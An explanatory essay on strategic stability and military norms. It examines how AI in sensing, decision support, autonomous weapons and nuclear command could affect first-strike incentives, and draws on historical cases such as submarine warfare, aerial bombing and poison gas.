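# How artificial intelligence affects strategic stability and the accepted rules of military rivalry

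## What strategic stability means, and where military AI enters

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states feel no pressure to strike first or to escalate, so war between them comes only by deliberate choice. American strategists worked the idea out in the 1950s, while the United States and the Soviet Union were building their nuclear arsenals, and governments still use it to judge weapons, war plans and treaties. It consists of crisis stability, in which neither side is tempted to attack once a confrontation has begun, and arms-race stability, in which neither side has a reason in peacetime to build more or different weapons because the other might. Both depend on weapons and on norms, the shared expectations about what each side may do without provoking the other. Scholars disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will weaken strategic stability and so make war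 between major powers more likely.

### First strikes, second strikes and the fear of surprise

Two American books published in 1946 set out the problem, as Michael Gerson recounts in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), a collection of essays on the term. Bernard Brodie expected atomic bombs to fall on cities, and thought victory would be worthless if the loser could retaliate. William Borden expected the two sides to attack each other's air bases, and thought the side that destroyed the other's bombers would win. Strategists now call Borden's kind of attack counterforce. It targets an opponent's weapons, especially nuclear ones, before its cities.

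In the early 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, found that the United States was badly exposed to such an attack. In a crisis the Air Force planned to fly its bombers to overseas bases, many of them within Soviet reach, and park them close together beside the fuel tanks. Wohlstetter calculated that 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers sent there. The United States had far more bombs than the Soviet Union at the time, but that superiority would have counted for little if few of its bombers survived an attack.

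A first strike is the opening nuclear attack, and a second strike is the retaliation by the forces that survive it. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still do unacceptable damage in return.

Wohlstetter worried mostly about American bombers. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that exposed bombers gave Moscow the same reason as Washington to launch at the first sign of attack, so each government had to worry that the other would strike out of fear. He described this as a worry about the enemy "striking us to keep us from striking him to keep him from striking us". Gerson points out that this argument assumed Soviet leaders would reason as Americans did, though American analysts had almost no evidence of how Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons.

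Schelling therefore called a weapon "good" if it could only hurt people and "bad" if it could destroy the other side's means of retaliation, because only the second kind gives an advantage to whoever shoots first. For most of the Cold War, submarine-launched missiles were the model of a "good" weapon because the submarines were hard to find and the missiles were too inaccurate to hit a silo. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told the Senate he was pleased that the Soviets were building forces the United States could not destroy.

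### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much the vulnerability of weapons can matter. Suppose a state loses nothing if peace holds, F if it strikes first, and S if it is struck first. Let p be the probability, as its leaders judge it, that the rival is about to attack. If they wait, they lose S with probability p and nothing otherwise, so their expected loss is p × S. If they strike, they lose F for certain. They therefore do better to strike when p × S is greater than F, or equivalently when p is greater than F/S.

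The following numbers are only illustrative. When both sides have secure arsenals, a first strike spares the attacker very little, because the victim's surviving missiles will still arrive. If F is 95 and S is 100, leaders would have to be more than 95 percent sure of an attack before striking made sense. When arsenals are vulnerable, a first strike destroys most of the missiles that would have been fired back, so F might be 40. The threshold then drops to 40 percent, even though neither government has become more hostile.

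The danger is greater because p can change. Suppose an ambiguous radar warning raises one side's estimate to 45 percent. If the arsenals are vulnerable, that side now has a reason to attack. Its rival can work this out and must raise its own estimate, which may then also pass 40 percent. The same warning would give neither side a reason to act if their arsenals were secure.

Among other simplifications, the model assumes that a government loses nothing by waiting if no nuclear attack comes, which is rarely true of one that is losing a conventional war or expects to be overthrown. If that loss is C instead of zero, the threshold becomes (F − C)/(S − C). With C at 30, it falls from 40 percent to about 14 percent for vulnerable arsenals, but only from 95 to about 93 percent for secure ones. On these numbers, political desperation and exposed weapons are much more dangerous together than either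 is alone.

The model also allows only two moves. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar, argues in Colby and Gerson's collection that a frightened state would more probably use a few nuclear weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than attempt a disarming strike. A state might also wait for firmer warning and launch while the enemy missiles were still in flight. And leaders must guess F, S and p under stress, with bad advice and poor communications. Cold War modellers concentrated on silo hardness and missile accuracy partly because they could measure them. Acton accepts the critics' point about those models but doesn't think it justifies dropping the concept. That seems right, because the incentive the model describes is real even though its arithmetic is crude.

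### Deterrence, and the balance between attack and defence

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack by making attack look worse than restraint. Deterrence by punishment threatens to hurt the opponent after an attack, as when a nuclear power promises to retaliate against cities. Deterrence by denial convinces the opponent that an attack will fail, for example by using minefields, air defences and well-placed troops. Large nuclear powers deter each other mainly by punishment, because no defence yet built could stop enough warheads to make a nuclear attack fail.

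The related concept of offence-defence balance is whether the weapons available at a given time make it easier to take territory and destroy forces or to protect them. When attack is easier, moving first is an advantage, and a state has trouble arming for its own safety without alarming its neighbours.

Nuclear weapons complicate this, because knowing that a technology is defensive tells us little about whether it is stabilising. An attacker has an overwhelming advantage against cities, but the result is fairly stable as long as the attacker has no such advantage against weapons. A missile defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop retaliation by a force that has already lost most of its missiles, and so make a first strike more tempting. In the foreword to the collection, Schelling recalls McNamara persuading the Soviets of this, and the United States and the Soviet Union limited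 such defences by treaty in 1972.

### Why scholars dispute the term

Strategic stability has never had an agreed definition. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary at the New START treaty talks, counted three usages. The narrowest refers to the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. A wider one refers to the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the widest refers to peaceful relations across a region or the world.

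Acton, whose definition is narrower than all of these, calls a relationship stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to change its forces out of fear that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. On this definition, crisis instability and arms-race instability both come from that fear and differ in how quickly a state acts on it. Within minutes, the fear can lead a state to launch. Within hours or days, it can lead to a higher alert, as in October 1969, when China's defence minister, Lin Biao, alerted the country's nuclear forces for fear of a Soviet attack. Over months, it can lead a state to move missiles it already has. Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, apparently in part because he had learned that the Americans had studied a first strike. Over years, the fear leads to new weapons.

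Elbridge Colby objects that there could be too much stability of this kind. If no state would ever consider using nuclear weapons first, an ambitious one could start a conventional war without much fear that it would turn nuclear. That mattered to American allies in Europe, who faced larger Soviet armies and relied on the American threat to escalate. Colby would therefore still call a situation stable if a state's only reason to use nuclear weapons would be to defend its vital interests against a major attack, when it has no reasonable alternative.

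Acton does not deny that there may be a trade-off between removing the temptation to strike first and deterring conventional attack, but objects that a wide definition hides it by putting two different risks under one term. I think most readers of the two essays would find that Acton has the better case on clarity, but Colby's worry remains whatever it is called.

The disagreement also bears on policy because Colby is now the Pentagon's under secretary for policy. In an August speech quoted by Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, he promised "rationally employable, limited options" for managing escalation in wars between great powers.

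Schelling took both sides of this argument. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on his legacy, contrasts his early work on avoiding unwanted war with a memo he wrote that President Kennedy read in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis. The memo advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons at all, it should use them to frighten Soviet leaders with the risk of a wider war, regardless of the targets' military value. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, pointed out that the Soviets could answer three weapons with six, and that sooner or later somebody would prefer to launch a full first strike.

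C. Dale Walton and Colin Gray, also writing in Colby and Gerson, object to the whole approach because they think politics starts wars and balancing arsenals does little to prevent them. Acton replies that advocates of stability never claimed otherwise, only that weapons should not add to the pressure for war once relations have broken down, for whatever reason.

Governments also define strategic stability differently. Washington and Moscow first agreed on how to use the term in a joint statement in June 1990, according to *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025). Russian officials have since extended it to conventional forces, while many Chinese writers associate it with symmetry and doubt that it applies to China's unequal relationship with the United States.

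A definition of moderate breadth works best for AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* keeps the core idea that war should start only if someone chooses it, and applies that idea beyond nuclear weapons. Acton's definition is more precise, but it would exclude a conventional war that began with a misread drone flight, and most military AI is in conventional forces.

### The nuclear setting in late 2026

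New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. The United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's limits informally, as Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. In May the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. China is also now a third large nuclear power, though its relative size is disputed. Perry World House writes of three nuclear "peers", but the Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2025* (2025) rejects that word for China, estimating that it has about 600 warheads against an American stockpile of 3,700. A third power makes it harder to decide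 how large a force should be, because one big enough to deter two rivals together may look to either of them as if it could disarm them. On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

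### Four military uses of AI

Most current military AI is machine learning, software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its uses fall into four groups, which affect different terms of the calculation above.

Sensing and tracking are the military uses of AI that matter most for nuclear forces. Algorithms pick objects out of images, radar and sonar, and quickly combine reports from many sensors. Submarines and mobile missile launchers survive mainly because they are hard to find, so better tracking could lower F, the losses a state would suffer by striking first.

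Decision-support systems rank targets, assess situations or propose options for a human commander. They could shift p, the estimate of what the rival is about to do, in either direction. A good system might show that an alarming manoeuvre is only an exercise. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, reviews several hopeful proposals of this kind and doubts them because they depend on transparent algorithms, common protocols and mutual trust, which rivals seldom have.

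Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Nearly all practical interest is in conventional drones and missiles, where the worry is the pace of fighting. A nuclear version is conceivable. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon. The US Air Force took the opposite approach with its B-21 bomber. Robin Rand, who then headed the command responsible for it, said he liked having a "man in the loop" for nuclear missions in particular.

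Support to nuclear command covers early warning, communications and planning. Automation in this area dates back at least to the Soviet Perimeter system, which used no machine learning. By most accounts, it would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected an attack and the General Staff did not respond. Machine learning adds a difficulty because there is no large record of real nuclear attacks, so engineers would have to train a warning system on simulated ones. Since 2022, the United States has promised to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve every action critical to a president's decision on nuclear use.

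A state's nuclear forces also affect how it uses AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that a state confident in its second strike has little reason to take risks with AI in its nuclear systems, but one that fears losing its leaders or missiles in a surprise attack may be tempted to automate warning or even launch. The article concedes that the evidence is thin because militaries have only begun to adopt these tools. If the argument holds, tracking may matter most of the four, because it could erode the confidence that keeps states cautious about automating nuclear command.

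## How shared expectations restrain rivals, and why new weapons upset them

A secure arsenal makes a nuclear first strike pointless, but it does little to help a government predict whether a rival will tolerate lesser acts, such as a drone flight near its coast or a raid on a depot across the border. Governments rely on norms to make those predictions. Scholars use the word "norm" for at least four different things, and a new weapon affects each differently.

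A legal rule is one that states have accepted as binding, usually in writing, such as the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans gas in war. Other governments can accuse a state of breaking it. A taboo works through revulsion, so leaders who feel it never consider the forbidden act. A tacit convention is a limit that each side keeps because it expects the other to keep it, with no agreement and perhaps no moral feeling. In the Korean War, American bombers mostly stayed out of China, and communist aircraft left American bases in Japan alone. A regularity is a pattern that nobody feels bound to continue. At one time European armies rarely campaigned in winter because the roads were bad and fodder was short, but a general who attacked in January broke no understanding with the enemy.

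These differences matter most when technology changes. Better roads and motor transport were enough to end the winter pause. A tacit convention can outlast its original reason as long as each side still trusts the other to keep it. A legal rule stays in force, but governments may argue about whether it covers a new device. A taboo may be very strong against one kind of weapon and absent for another that does similar harm.

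It is often hard to tell which of these is at work. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If a taboo explains this, leaders would hold back even when they expected to gain from using one. If a convention explains it, they would hold back only while they expected their rivals to do the same. If it is a regularity, the occasion to use one has not arisen. A memo for the Stanton Foundation (2022) raises the question of whether the aversion to nuclear use would survive if better targeting, helped by machine learning, made mobile missile launchers easier to destroy. Nobody can answer that from the record, because the major powers' arsenals have been fairly secure for most of the time since 1945.

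### How rivals settle on limits without talking

The standard account of tacit conventions is Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960. Schelling begins with people who want to coordinate but cannot communicate. Two parachutists who land apart with the same map must each guess where the other will go, knowing that the other is guessing too. They can often meet if the map has one conspicuous feature, such as a single crossroads, which Schelling called a focal point.

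Focal points also work when interests conflict. Schelling asked 40 people to each claim a share of $100, knowing they would get nothing if their claim and a partner's totaled more than $100. Thirty-six claimed $50. In another test, people playing rival commanders each had to choose a line for their troops to occupy, and the two sides would fight if their lines overlapped or left a large gap. On one side, 14 of 22 people drew the line exactly along a river, as did most people on the other side. Across both sides, the 15 people who ignored the river drew 14 different lines.

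The river can serve as a stopping line even if it favors one side, because troops who retreat to it can expect the enemy to expect a stand there. If they retreat a mile further, they have no obvious place to stop, and the enemy will assume that they can be pushed back again. Schelling makes the same point about haggling. Someone who comes down from 60 percent to 50 can hold firm, but if they come down to 49, they look likely to keep conceding.

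Limits in war work in a similar way, which is why Schelling thought all-or-nothing limits held better than limits of degree. A rule of "no gas" avoids the questions that "some gas" would raise about how much, where and against whom, and the armies of the Second World War largely kept to it. If two states at war tacitly accepted the use of only small nuclear weapons, one might take "small" to mean five kilotons and the other fifteen, and after the first dispute neither would know how far the next escalation would go. To illustrate this, Schelling proposed an exercise in which several people each write down a limit on nuclear use without consulting each other, and win a prize only if they all write the same one. He predicted that anyone who chose something more elaborate than a simple, discrete limit would find that few others had chosen it too.

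On this account, the line between nuclear and other weapons rests on tradition. Small nuclear weapons were already blurring the physical difference in the 1950s, but Schelling thought the line could survive because each side still expected the other to observe it. He also thought governments could strengthen or weaken it. Talks on a nuclear test ban would make nuclear weapons seem more distinct from other weapons, while using nuclear explosives for large earth-moving projects would make them seem more ordinary. A single use in war would probably destroy most of the line's authority.

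Schelling's tests were small and informal, and the players probably shared much of their culture. Rival governments may not find the same things obvious. Schelling said that the restraint in Korea and the non-use of gas were better evidence that war could be limited than his theory was. He also saw that a state may not want clear limits. If Soviet leaders thought that fear of an uncontrollable war was holding the Americans back, they had a reason to avoid any discussion of how to control one.

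### The argument that new weapons make war more likely

Schelling's account leads to a worry about new technology, which runs as follows:

1. Stability between rivals rests partly on shared expectations about what each may do.
2. Those expectations attach to particular weapons and to visible categories of act.
3. A new technology falls outside the categories, or changes what it pays a state to do.
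4. States field new weapons faster than expectations about them settle.
5. So each important new weapon opens an interval in which the risk of war is higher.

*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a collection of essays, warns that new technologies can upset policymakers' settled expectations and routines during a crisis. McCauley (2026), in *Promise or peril?*, argues that AI decision-support systems could change how commanders calculate violence and so shift the norms and thresholds of warfare. A threshold is a step, such as the first death, that both sides treat as changing the nature of the conflict.

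The claim that stability rests partly on expectations is fairly secure. Fear of retaliation restrains a government only if it has some idea of what would provoke retaliation, and it gets that idea from expectations. This holds even if, as a sceptic could argue, fear of retaliation would have kept both sides from using gas in the Second World War without any convention. Expectations matter less for a massive nuclear attack, where nobody doubts the response, than for small acts whose meaning is open to argument.

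Many of the limits that rivals expect each other to observe, though not all, concern weapons and visible acts. Schelling's examples include borders, the nationality of troops, and the line between sending an ally equipment and sending it soldiers. Lin-Greenberg (2023), in *Evaluating Escalation*, ranks the steps of a conflict by the means a state uses, and finds that drones and cyber operations have made escalation harder to define and measure. Other limits concern the target or the damage, and new weapons disturb these much less. If two rivals have an understanding that neither will strike the other's capital, a strike with an AI-guided missile breaks it just as plainly as a strike with an older one.

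### When old rules cover new weapons

Whether a new technology falls outside the existing categories depends a good deal on how people defined them. In *Convergent Flexibility*, the political scientist Justin Key Canfil (2026) separates two properties of rules that people often confuse. A rule is vague if opposing readings of it are equally plausible, and general if it covers a broad class of things. In 1885, a park could have banned "horse-drawn carriages" or "vehicles". The motor car, invented the next year, would have escaped the first ban but not the second.

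Canfil tested the idea on 450 law students and lawyers, mostly trained at leading American law schools, through a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes. They read about an imaginary treaty, set in 2039, that capped each country at 1,000 "restricted" satellites, and advised on whether a new satellite counted towards the cap. Canfil varied three things at random. The satellite was either much like earlier ones or flew an unfamiliar path that never exactly repeated. The treaty defined restricted satellites in either specific or general terms. The client was either a neutral registry or the government that had built the satellite and badly wanted to launch it.

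When the treaty's wording was specific, the lawyers readily applied it to the familiar satellite but not to the novel one. Canfil puts the effect at nearly five points on a seven-point scale. When the wording was general, they tended to restrict both satellites. The client's wishes had no statistically significant effect on their conclusions but did affect their reasons. Those advising the registry relied on the plain meaning of the text, while those advising the government more often warned that a strained reading would damage its credibility.

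This is good evidence that novelty alone does not defeat a rule. It is weaker evidence about vagueness, because Canfil put some vague clauses into the general version to make the test harder, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of novelty and vagueness. The lawyers also risked losing only a prize, and a lawyer's opinion about a rule is quite different from a general's willingness to obey it.

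Two historical cases offer a more practical test. The Geneva Protocol condemns poisonous "or other gases" in a few hundred words, and most governments read it as covering the strong tear gas that the United States used in Vietnam. American officials decided that they could not credibly join the Protocol while insisting otherwise, and Washington renounced most wartime uses before ratifying. Canfil contrasts this with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which lists chemicals in detail but omitted the Soviet nerve agents called novichok. The contrast is weaker than Canfil suggests, because the convention also has a general clause banning any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not. Even with that clause taken into account, the case favours general rules, since the clause covered what the lists had missed.

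The pattern extends beyond chemistry. American work on lasers caused a dispute under the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Stealth aircraft gave the United States a large advantage for decades, but nobody contested their legality. *System Shocks*, Canfil's earlier doctoral thesis, concludes more broadly that only some of the technologies that disrupt warfare also disrupt the rules.

A weapon can also be clearly covered by an existing limit and still weaken it by changing governments' incentives. Suppose a tacit limit is worth 10 to a government if both sides keep it and −20 if only that government does, while abandoning the limit is worth 1 whatever the rival does. If q is the probability that the rival will keep the limit, the expected value of keeping it is 10q − 20(1 − q), or 30q − 20. The government therefore does better by keeping the limit only when q is above 70 percent.

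Suppose q is 85 percent, above the 70 percent needed for the limit to hold. If a new weapon raises the value of abandoning the limit from 1 to 4, q must be above 80 percent, and the limit still holds. If the weapon instead leaves that value unchanged but creates doubt about whether the limit covers it, q might fall to 75 percent, which is still above the original 70. If both happen, q is 75 percent but must be above 80, so the government abandons the limit. The numbers are invented, but they show how a convention could survive either disturbance alone and fail under both. The rival can make the same calculation, which lowers q further.

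### Whether the interval is real, and whether it is dangerous

States can field weapons faster than they can agree on treaties. By the end of 2021, eight years of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons had produced virtually no common ground, according to *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*. But militaries also adopt new technology more slowly than inventors develop it. Perry World House argues that how fast militaries can absorb AI matters more than how fast AI improves, and that an agreement reached now would apply to capabilities that stay in flux for years rather than months.

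Slow adoption gives negotiators more time, so diplomacy is not always too late. But it can make tacit limits harder to form, because rivals develop these by watching how each other uses a weapon and how others respond, and slow adoption gives them less to observe. War can also speed up adoption a great deal.

Even if the interval exists, it need not be dangerous. A government unsure of where its rival draws the line may become more careful. Schelling's theory of threats relies on this, holding that a state can deter by letting a crisis look hard to control. But this caution depends on leaders knowing that they are uncertain. A commander who wrongly assumes that the rival won't treat the loss of a drone as an act of war has no reason to hold back, and may start what strategists call inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because one side crosses a threshold it did not know the other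 held.

Early uses of a weapon are also risky because they set precedents. Schelling imagined the United States using nuclear weapons to defend Quemoy, a small island held by Taiwan's government just off the Chinese coast. He thought Moscow and Beijing would then care more about refusing a submissive role than about the island, because their response would help set the rules for later wars. With lesser weapons too, a government may respond to the first incident of its kind more harshly than the damage deserves, so as not to seem to accept it. This is probably the best reason to think that the interval is riskier than the period after it.

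### Politics, doctrine and steadying technologies

Many scholars doubt that any of this matters much compared with politics. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge examined three Cold War cases and found little sign that new technology drives escalation by itself. South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns*, which applies her argument to India and Pakistan, explains that she treats technology as an intervening variable, which may be necessary for escalation in some cases but is not enough to cause it. In this view, leaders start with political aims and a doctrine for how their forces will fight, then look for weapons that suit them.

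*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* also questions the history that early strategists relied on. They remembered Pearl Harbor as an attack out of nowhere, but Washington had demanded that Japan give up its gains in China and Southeast Asia, and both governments understood that this made war very likely. They believed that railway timetables had forced unwilling leaders into war in 1914, but most historians now see a deliberate political process. The fiercest arms race of the mid-nineteenth century, between the British and French navies, did not lead to war between them.

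These corrections are strong evidence against any claim that weapons start wars by themselves. They weaken the five-step argument less, because it requires only that expectations be one restraint among several. If an escalation would not have happened without a particular technology, a government trying to prevent the next one has reason to care about that technology. The record also lacks the most important case, a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. The historical work does establish that the same weapon will be far more dangerous between two states already close to war than between two that are not.

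Kroenig (2021) argues in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* that the effect of a technology depends on who has it. New weapons would probably reinforce stability in the hands of the United States and its allies, which want to preserve the existing order, while rivals that want to overturn that order could use the same weapons for aggression. However, the rivals would also have to believe that American weapons are safe, and leaders in Beijing or Moscow are unlikely to accept an American judgement on that.

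Some technologies may also steady a rivalry. In *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?*, Nelson (2025) argues that certain new weapons could strengthen defences or make it easier for a state to arm without alarming its neighbours. Nelson thinks this is more likely if the technology spreads widely and arms control limits the qualities of weapons instead of their numbers. Commercial satellites are an existing example of a steadying technology. The Loop's *Using emerging technology for escalation management* describes how, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, outsiders could use satellite images to check whether Russia's nuclear threats matched what its forces were doing.

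However, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) shows that improved monitoring does not always make arms control easier, because a state that opens itself to inspection also gives its rival intelligence. A satellite image showing that missile launchers have not moved can calm a crisis by disproving a rumour, but it also reveals where the launchers are, which can make a first strike more tempting.

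### Why states wait to make rules

Governments seldom agree on rules before a weapon exists, though doing so could shorten this potentially dangerous interval. The usual explanation is the Collingridge dilemma, named after the academic David Collingridge. While a technology is young, nobody can foresee its effects well enough to regulate it, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is hard to change. Azure Forum's *Emerging AI governance for international security* applies this dilemma to AI.

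Canfil (2019), in *Controlling Tomorrow*, thinks this is incomplete, because states sometimes foresee the harm and still wait. He attributes the delay to secrecy. The leading state hides its work so that rivals cannot copy it, and the rivals hide theirs, so the leader cannot tell how close they are. While it believes its lead is long, a ban looks like giving up an advantage for nothing. By the time it discovers that a rival has nearly caught up, the weapon is already emerging or in service, and the leader is in a competition it cannot win.

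A leading state will favor early restraint only if it is unusually far-sighted and has reason to suspect that its advantage will be brief. Canfil supports the argument with a formal model, a set of agreements since 1850, and two little-known cases, weather weapons and systems for launching missiles from the deep sea. The Belfer Center's seminar notice *Controlling Tomorrow* describes the puzzle more bluntly, as governments spending scarce money on weapons they later scrap.

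States also want to keep their options open while a technology is still being adopted, a point for which Perry World House cites Canfil's 2026 article *The Opacity Trap*. In the work on treaties, Canfil argues that even when states negotiate, the one that is ahead has an incentive to prefer narrow wording. States without a new weapon can accuse its owner of a violation if the treaty covers it, but must persuade the owner to renegotiate if it does not. This is largely why Soviet negotiators kept their new nerve agents secret during the chemical weapons talks. A state unsure of keeping its lead should prefer broader wording, since it may soon need to rely on it.

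### Why AI is hard to fence off

AI makes these problems worse because it is a general-purpose technology. Software that recognises objects in photographs can count trees or find missile launchers. *Dual Use Deception* identifies two properties that decide how hard a technology is to control. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one. When it is low, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to check compliance. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, an inspection risks exposing secrets unrelated to the agreement. Long-range rockets have low integration because they do little except carry warheads and launch satellites. AI has low distinguishability and high integration, since military and civilian software can be nearly identical and the same systems may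 support logistics, intelligence and targeting.

AI also lacks the obvious boundary that Schelling's limits need. "No AI in war" has the same form as "no gas", but governments would not agree on whether it covered a missile that recognises its target, a radar that filters out birds or a program that schedules fuel deliveries. "Only a little AI" is a limit of degree, with the same weaknesses as "some gas". Wording alone cannot solve this. Canfil's results favour broad categories, but the lawyers in the experiment could agree on what a satellite was.

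States can instead limit how a decision is made, for instance by requiring that a human approve any nuclear launch. Such a limit is all-or-nothing and simple to state, and Perry World House observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches on its own. But a rival can see gas on a battlefield or troops crossing a river, and can't see an approval given inside a command post. Perry World House also points out that, because much military AI has commercial origins, standards and testing practices are already partly public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than classified ones. That would help governments write a rule about human approval, but a rival would still have little way of checking whether a commander had studied the machine's recommendation or merely accepted it.

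## What earlier military technologies did to accepted rules

History can help test the worry that new weapons upset expectations faster than rivals can rebuild them. Writers on the subject most often cite submarines, bombers, poison gas, the railways that carried armies to the front in 1914, and nuclear weapons. For each, it helps to know what rivals accepted beforehand, what the technology changed, what followed, and how long a new rule took to form.

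### Submarines and the prize rules

In 1914 the law on attacking merchant ships was old and detailed. Under the prize rules, a warship could stop an enemy merchant ship, send a party aboard to examine its papers, and take ship and cargo to port as a "prize" for a court to judge. It could fire on a ship that fled or resisted. A captain who could not bring the prize into port could sink it, but only after moving everyone aboard to safety.

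A cruiser could follow these rules easily, but a submarine had a crew of a few dozen, no room for passengers and a hull that a single shell could hole. To comply, it had to surface beside a ship that might have a gun and could radio for help. German captains still mostly followed the rules at first. In October 1914, a U-boat sank the British steamer *Glitra* off Norway, the first merchant ship lost to a submarine, after the crew had taken to the lifeboats.

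Compliance soon became more dangerous. Britain armed its merchant ships, told their captains to ram submarines, and sent out decoy ships with hidden guns. In February 1915 Germany, under a British blockade that also stretched the law, declared the waters around the British Isles a war zone. In May a U-boat torpedoed the liner *Lusitania* without warning and killed nearly 1,200 people, 128 of them Americans. American protests persuaded Germany to restrict its submarine attacks for much of the next two years. Germany lifted the restrictions in February 1917, after its naval staff calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. The United States entered the war in April.

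The prize rules failed because following them had become dangerous for submarines, and ignoring them seemed likely to bring Germany victory. Nobody seriously doubted that the rules covered submarines. But Germany had the same submarines in 1916, when it mostly held back, so its decision to abandon the rules in 1917 also depended on how much its leaders feared American entry into the war.

After the war, governments tried to restore the old rule. A 1922 treaty on submarines never came into force. The London naval treaty of 1930 included a rule on them, and a protocol of November 1936 repeated it word for word when that treaty was about to expire. The protocol provides that submarines "must conform to the rules of international law to which surface vessels are ...". It has 53 parties, according to lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936), a Swedish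 legal database's copy of the text. Many governments gave up nothing by joining. The UK Government's *UK Depositary Status List* shows that landlocked Afghanistan, Austria and Czechoslovakia joined in 1937.

States had taken 22 years to agree on the rule, and Germany had joined the protocol too, but the protocol had not fixed the problem that broke the rule the first time. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a U-boat captain sank the liner *Athenia* against orders, apparently mistaking it for an armed cruiser. Germany denied responsibility and briefly tightened its restrictions, then lifted them one by one. By August 1940, less than a year into the war, its submarines were sinking ships on sight all around Britain. The United States had gone to war in 1917 largely over this practice, but it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor. The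 judges at Nuremberg found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the protocol but did not base his sentence on this, because the British and American navies had done much the same.

### Bombing from the air

Governments made a rule about aerial bombing before bombers existed. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, they agreed not to drop explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". The ban ran for only five years because an American delegate, William Crozier, argued that accurate bombing might one day shorten wars. By the time a second conference met to renew it in 1907, airships could fly under power, and several of the strongest military states, including Germany and France, refused to sign.

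The 1907 conference extended an existing rule against bombarding undefended towns to cover attack "by whatever means", which was general enough to include aircraft. But "undefended" was a term from land warfare, where an army has no need to shell a town it can march into. That reasoning did not apply to bombers, which cannot occupy a town, and almost any city with troops or anti-aircraft guns could count as defended.

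*Most Humane of All Weapons*, an article on air power and the norm against attacking civilians, points out that European powers used aircraft to subdue colonial populations before the First World War. During that war, German airships and bombers killed about 1,400 people in Britain. In 1923 a commission of jurists drafted rules that would have limited bombing to military objectives, but no government adopted them.

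When the Second World War began on 1 September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the belligerents not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. German bombing killed thousands of people in Warsaw that month, but Britain and Germany mostly avoided bombing each other's cities until May 1940. After German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, Britain began attacking industry in the Ruhr. In August, German crews who had apparently lost their way bombed central London. Churchill sent bombers to Berlin the next night, and in September Hitler turned the German air force on London.

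The limit eroded further largely because bombers were inaccurate. Heavy losses in daylight forced the British to fly at night, when crews could rarely find a factory. A 1941 British study found that only about one in three crews who believed they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Wrage, in *Compliance with Aerial Bombing Norms*, records a joke among American bomber crews that they could hit any city as long as it was big enough. An air force that can hit only cities must give up almost all bombing to spare them. In February 1942 British orders made the morale of German civilians the main target, and in March 1945 American bombers killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night.

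An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911, but states did not write a full set of rules against bombing civilians until 1977. By then guided bombs were starting to make such rules easier to obey. Wrage compares the Second World War with the period from 1990 to 2004 and links better observance of the norm against bombing civilians in the later period to precision weapons. But *Most Humane of All Weapons* argues that air forces redefined the norm so that careful targeting came to matter more than how many civilians died. Both could be right, because a more accurate weapon can spare civilians and also make it easier to excuse the deaths it does cause.

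### Poison gas

The 1899 conference also banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". In April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened nearly 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it into the French lines. Defenders of the attack argued that a cylinder is not a projectile. The attack seems to illustrate Canfil's point that narrow wording fails when a weapon takes a new form, although a more general rule against "poison or poisoned weapons" was also in force and did not stop it either.

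Britain used gas within five months of Ypres, and by 1918 all the main armies on the Western Front relied on it. By the usual estimate, gas killed about 90,000 people, a small share of the war's dead. Masks had improved quickly, the wind was unreliable, and contaminated ground slowed the attacker as well as the defender. In 1925, governments signed the Geneva Protocol, but many reserved the right to reply in kind, so in practice the protocol banned only first use.

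Italy broke the Geneva Protocol by using gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. In Europe during the Second World War, both sides expected gas attacks, and Britain gave masks to almost its whole population. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies didn't know about. But neither side used gas on the battlefield, even though the Nazi state was using it to murder millions of people in its camps.

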